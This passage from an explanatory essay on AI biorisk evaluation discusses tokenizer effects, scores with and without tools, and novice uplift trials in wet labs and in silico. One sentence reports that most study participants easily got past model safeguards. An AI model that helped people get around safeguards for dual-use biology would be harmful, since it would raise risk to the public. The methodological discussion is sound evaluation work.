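Suppose that without tools, A gets 70% of the pasted items right and B gets 50%. With tools, they get 88% and 82%. The gap between them shrinks from 20 points to 6, an interaction of 14 points, which suggests that tools removed most of the tokenizer effect. If A scores 90% and B scores 89% when the string is provided in a file, the gap is only 1 point, so copying the string probably accounts for about 5 of the remaining 6 points.

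The spaced condition helps test what caused the original gap between A and B. Both scores may fall because the format is unfamiliar. But if the gap shrinks from 20 points to 5, the way their tokenizers split the unspaced string is a likely explanation for most of the original gap. The result would be less convincing if the spaced format were much less familiar to one version than to the other.

Scores near 100% could make the experiment misleading. In an earlier example, a tokenizer penalty reduced a model's chance of success from 50% to 27% without tools and from 98% to 95% with them. The interaction, which is the difference between these two drops, is about 20 points, even though the tools only made the item easier and left the penalty in the statistical model unchanged. Researchers can check for this by comparing log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance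 of failure. On this scale, the penalty is 1 unit in both conditions, so the interaction is zero. Log-odds are hard to estimate when a model almost never fails, so the test also needs items that remain difficult with tools.

A separate problem is that even model versions with identical training may not write code equally well, because their tokenizers also split the code differently. The researchers therefore need control items that require similar programs but use strings that the tokenizers don't split differently. These could be sequences of symbols, each of which is a single token in every version.

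Suppose A and B do equally well on the control items without tools, but B does 4 points better with them. The interaction on those items is 0 − (−4), or 4 points, which reflects B's better use of tools. Subtracting it from the 14-point interaction on the main items leaves 10 points that tools removed by dealing with the string itself. Limits should be in steps or characters, with token limits high enough that almost no attempt reaches them. Otherwise, a version that needs more tokens could reach the limit before finishing, and the experiment would mix that effect with copying errors.

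The test needs a manageable number of items. If the four measured success rates are independent and near 50%, the interaction has a standard error of about 1/√N, where N is the number of items. An interaction of 10 points would be two standard errors from zero with 400 items, and one of 5 points would need 1,600. Detecting them reliably would take about twice as many items, although using the same items in every condition should reduce the error somewhat. Training the models would cost much more than running the test.

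A cheaper version would run the five conditions on commercial models, but then A and B would differ in their training as well as their tokenizers. Even Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, from the same company, differ in other ways. The interaction would measure how much tools narrow the gap between two products, which is useful, but it couldn't identify the tokenizer as the cause. A developer planning to change tokenizers could avoid this problem by training otherwise identical small models with the old and new ones and running the full test before the change.

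## Do tool-free scores understate what models can do in practice?

Tool-free scores probably understate how well models can handle questions about exact strings in practice, because many users can also run software that works on those strings. The effect on a test's overall score depends on how many such questions the test contains. Even scores with tools are a weak guide to what someone could achieve in a laboratory. In the largest public laboratory trial so far, novices with access to models completed the main set of tasks no more often than novices without access.

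### The argument for testing with tools

US AISI argued in its first joint report with UK AISI that when tools significantly improve a model's results, testing with tools gives a more accurate picture of real benefits and risks, because people who use models often have similar tools.

This applies only to questions where tools help, which in that report were the sequence questions but not the cloning ones. Tools also made the comparison with the human experts fairer. US AISI ran LAB-Bench without tools to match the benchmark's original results, and noted that many of the human scores had depended on software the models lacked. A model that scores below the experts in that comparison might still know as much biology as they do.

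The claim that users have similar tools is harder to assess. Biopython, RDKit and Ghidra are free and run on an ordinary laptop, so cost isn't much of an obstacle. Whether the model can use them matters more. Some chat products run Python on the company's servers, but users can't always add libraries. A coding agent on the user's computer can usually install whatever it needs. Someone using a chat product that can't run code gets roughly the tool-free performance, unless they run the model's code themselves.

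Running the code takes some skill. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave the coding tasks to only 47 of their 57 biology novices, those who had a science or engineering background and knew Python. A coding agent makes programming skill less necessary, but a user who knows no biology may still accept a wrong answer from code that treats a circular plasmid as linear.

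Other users give models far more resources than a standard test does. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026), Anthropic's biology laboratory ran 950 agents for 21 hours on a huge database of DNA sequences. They picked out 3,500 enzymes of one type, which the company narrowed to the 20 most interesting. A Copenhagen researcher says he had already found the same thing, and other scientists called the result early and incremental. Even if the result isn't new, a test that gives one model Python and a few attempts can't show what a search on that scale might achieve.

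Evaluators know that their tools are not the best available. US AISI and UK AISI spent much less on each task than a human expert would have cost, and warned that the results might therefore understate what the models could do. In UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), two weeks of work on a cyber agent raised its score by nearly 10 percentage points with the same model. The improved agent also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens. UK AISI changed the agent's instructions, tools and structure together, so the gain doesn't show how much the tools contributed.

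A public product may also refuse a dangerous request that the model would answer in a test, so a score measured with tools could overstate what the public can do, though perhaps not by much. In Zhang and colleagues' study, almost 90% of the participants who used models showed no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards. Those models were from 2025, and newer safeguards may work better.

### A test with 100 questions

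A hypothetical biology test has 40 questions about strings, such as where an enzyme cuts a sequence, and 60 that need judgment, such as whether a protocol would work. Without tools, a model gets half of each type right and scores 50%. With Biopython, it gets 90% of the string questions right, but still only half of the judgment questions. Its score rises to 66% (36 plus 30 correct answers), 16 points above the tool-free score.

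The difference equals the share of string questions multiplied by the gain on them, here 0.4 × 40 = 16 points. The next table uses the same model and tools and changes only the mix of questions.

| String questions out of 100 | Without tools | With tools | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 54% | 4 |
| 40 | 50% | 66% | 16 |
| 80 | 50% | 82% | 32 |

A 16-point gain in a model's score from tools therefore partly reflects the test. Evaluators could avoid this problem by reporting scores for the two types of question separately.

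The tool-free score can also understate one model more than another. Suppose a second model is equally good at judgment, but its tokenizer lowers its tool-free score on the string questions to 30%. Its overall score without tools is then 42%, 8 points below the first model's. If Biopython raises its score on the string questions to 90% too, its overall score rises to 66%, the same as the first model's with tools. The 8-point gap is therefore real only for users without Biopython, such as those with a basic chat window.

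A count of correct answers also doesn't show how steps combine in a real project. Suppose each step succeeds or fails independently. If a project needs one string step and one judgment step, the tool raises the chance of finishing from 25% to 45%. With one string step and three judgment steps, the chance rises from about 6% to 11%. Even perfect string handling would raise it only to 12.5%, because the model would still have to get three judgments right.

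### When a tool lowers the score

US AISI added in a footnote that a model can do worse with a tool if it chooses to use it and makes a mistake. The models in ChemToolAgent seem to have done this on many exam-style questions. When this happens, users may be less likely to give the model that tool, or may give it better instructions.

The realistic score is therefore closer to the better of the two conditions for each type of question than to the tool condition. Suppose access to Biopython lowers the model's judgment score in the 100-question test from 50% to 45%. With tools available throughout, the model answers 36 string questions and 27 judgment questions correctly, for a score of 63%. A user who turned the tools on only for string questions would get 66%.

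This matters more when the test has few string questions. With 10 string questions and 90 judgment questions, the model would score 49.5% with tools and 50% without them. An evaluator who looked only at the totals might decide that Biopython was useless, although a user who used it only for the string questions would score 54%.

Evaluators also have to pick the better condition without looking at the correct answers. If a model has a 50% chance of getting each question right in each condition, and the two results are independent, it will get 75% of the questions right in at least one of them. But a user who sees two different answers doesn't know which is correct, so 75% would be much too high. It would be fair only where answers are easy to check, as when the answer is a password that the user can try.

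Taking the higher of two total scores causes a smaller version of the same error. If both conditions have the same true score and their measured scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 5 points, the higher measured score will be about 3 points too high on average. Evaluators can avoid this by using one set of questions to decide when the model gets tools and another set to measure its score.

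### What tool-free scores are still good for

A tool-free score is the better measure of what a model knows and can work out on its own. It is also the only score worth collecting for many questions. For example, US AISI tested models on laboratory protocols, figures and tables without its sequence software because it didn't expect the software to help.

Tool-free tests are also easy to run, since the model can answer each question in one reply and the evaluator doesn't need an isolated machine to run code. They are useful as a first screen mainly when the model scores high, which is already a reason to test it more thoroughly. A low score on a test full of DNA sequences doesn't rule out dangerous capability, because a free software library might raise that score to 90%. A low score on questions about judgment is more reassuring.

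Tool-free scores also help explain changes from one model to the next. Suppose next year's model, run in a new harness, scores 72% on the 100-question test, up from 66%. If its judgment score has risen from 50% to 60% both with and without tools, the model has probably improved. If its tool-free scores are unchanged, the new harness is a more likely cause.

### A laboratory trial with novices

US AISI suggested following up its question sets with human uplift studies, which measure how much better people do with a model than without one. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory.

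The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI along with the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance on five tasks modelled on the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using non-pathogenic stand-ins. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

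The main outcome was finishing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA into plasmids (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus. Four people with models finished all three, compared with five without. The table leaves out the first task, basic practice with pipettes. A ratio above 1 means the group with models did better. The success rates in the last three rows were calculated from the differences and ratios that Hong and colleagues report.

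| Task | With models | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 15.6% | 18.4% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 18.2% | 11.8% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 10.4% | 6.6% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

Every interval includes 1, so each of these differences could be due to chance. But the results don't show that models made no difference. For the main outcome, the interval is consistent with anything between a fall from 6.6% to under 2% and a rise to about 17%. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but so few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

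They later combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that people with AI models succeeded 1.42 times as often on a typical task as people without them, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. A modest benefit therefore seems more likely than none, and a very large one seems unlikely for those models and users.

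The cloning task is the closest to the sequence questions in LAB-Bench. Participants received the sequences of 17 DNA fragments and two target plasmids, and had to work out which fragments and reagents they needed. The models often suggested the wrong sequences and reagents. Participants with models made their first request for materials sooner than those without, but requested the correct materials at about the same rate. Joe Torres, one of the researchers, said the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (May 2026).

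Sequence software might have prevented some of those errors, since a program can check whether fragments join into the target plasmid. But Hong and colleagues randomized access to models, not to software. Their participants worked in a browser on Chromebooks, after four hours of general training in using models. The trial therefore can't show whether a model's score with Biopython predicts how much it would help someone in the lab.

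The trial also used mid-2025 models, such as Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with GPT-5 becoming available partway through. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst-case risk or the effect of adding better tools. No one appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models.

### Better results on a screen

Models have made a much larger difference to novices doing computer-based tasks. Zhang and colleagues compared novices who had models with those who had only the internet, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Accuracy was about 5% with only the internet and just over 17% with models, roughly three and a half times higher. The paper reports that models made novices 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

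One of the largest gains came on a task that people could solve with code. On the fragment-design task from ABC-Bench, novices with models averaged 0.78 out of 1, against 0.17 for those without. The groups were small, since most of the 47 programmers did only one task. On a long virology design task, the group with models scored slightly lower, 0.53 against 0.58. Zhang and colleagues think this was because everyone had received the key scientific paper, so there was less for a model to add.

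UK AISI reports a similar result for written protocols. Non-experts who used models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with those who used only the internet. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that people with Claude also wrote much better plans for acquiring a biological weapon. But the company saw no benefit from the model in a 2024 laboratory trial with eight people and basic protocols. Both groups did surprisingly well, which left little room for the model to help.

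UK AISI is more positive about laboratory work. It says that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard tasks with a model, and that those who interacted with the model more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no clear link between interaction and success in cell culture. UK AISI gives few details of its studies, so it's hard to say why the results differ. Even if the link is real, it might only mean that more persistent people also asked more questions.

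A model can also score higher alone than when a novice is using it. On LAB-Bench, the best model in Zhang and colleagues' study scored 61% by itself, while novices using models scored 42%. The novices may have rejected good answers or asked for the wrong kind of help. Testing a model alone may therefore overstate what a novice could do through a chat window, but be more accurate for someone who hands the whole task to an agent.

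Skilled users may get much more from tools, but the evidence is hard to interpret. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) describes a project in which GPT-5 designed experiments for a robotic laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The team cut the cost of making a protein from $698 to $422 per gram. The biggest improvement came when GPT-5 gained access to the internet, a computer and data analysis tools. But the team switched to a better DNA template and improved the cell extract at the same time, so it is unclear how much the tools contributed.

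### Epoch AI's critique

In June 2025, before the laboratory trial had begun, Ho and Berg of the research organization Epoch AI reviewed how eight developers tested for biological risk. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (2025), they argue that a low score on a public biology test is a good sign that a model adds little risk, but that a high score is very hard to interpret. Models had already reached or passed expert scores on most of these tests, which leave out much of the work of making a weapon.

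A low score is evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability only if the test gave the model the tools an attacker would have. With or without tools, a model can score high and still be little help in practice. Biopython, for example, can raise a model's score on sequence questions without making it better at helping someone keep cells alive.

Ho and Berg also show how access to information can make a question less relevant. For its protocol questions, LAB-Bench puts errors into published protocols and has models find them. An attacker with a web browser could look up the correct version. Some questions might therefore reveal little about risk even if evaluators gave models every available tool.

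Ho and Berg give two main reasons why some experts doubt that chatbots could enable an attack. Laboratory work depends on physical skills that are hard to put into words, and it requires equipment and materials that are hard to get without attracting attention. Ho and Berg think existing tests largely miss both, though they suspect that skeptics exaggerate the importance of physical skill. They still think Anthropic was right to add safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, because the tests couldn't rule out a serious risk.

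They warned that laboratory trials could also mislead in either direction, and both concerns apply to the trial by Hong and colleagues. The researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory, which removed an obstacle a real attacker would face. But the participants had only eight weeks, couldn't study the tasks at home and had much less reason to persist than a determined attacker.

The trial offers some support for Ho and Berg's doubts about physical skill. More than half of the novices without models succeeded at cell culture, which experts had expected to be hard because it depends on careful handling and a trained eye. Only 18% of them succeeded at molecular cloning, which begins with analysing sequences. If that analysis stopped many of them, a model that used sequence software well could help novices more than the models in the trial did. But cloning also involves growing bacteria and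 purifying DNA, and many may have failed at those steps instead.
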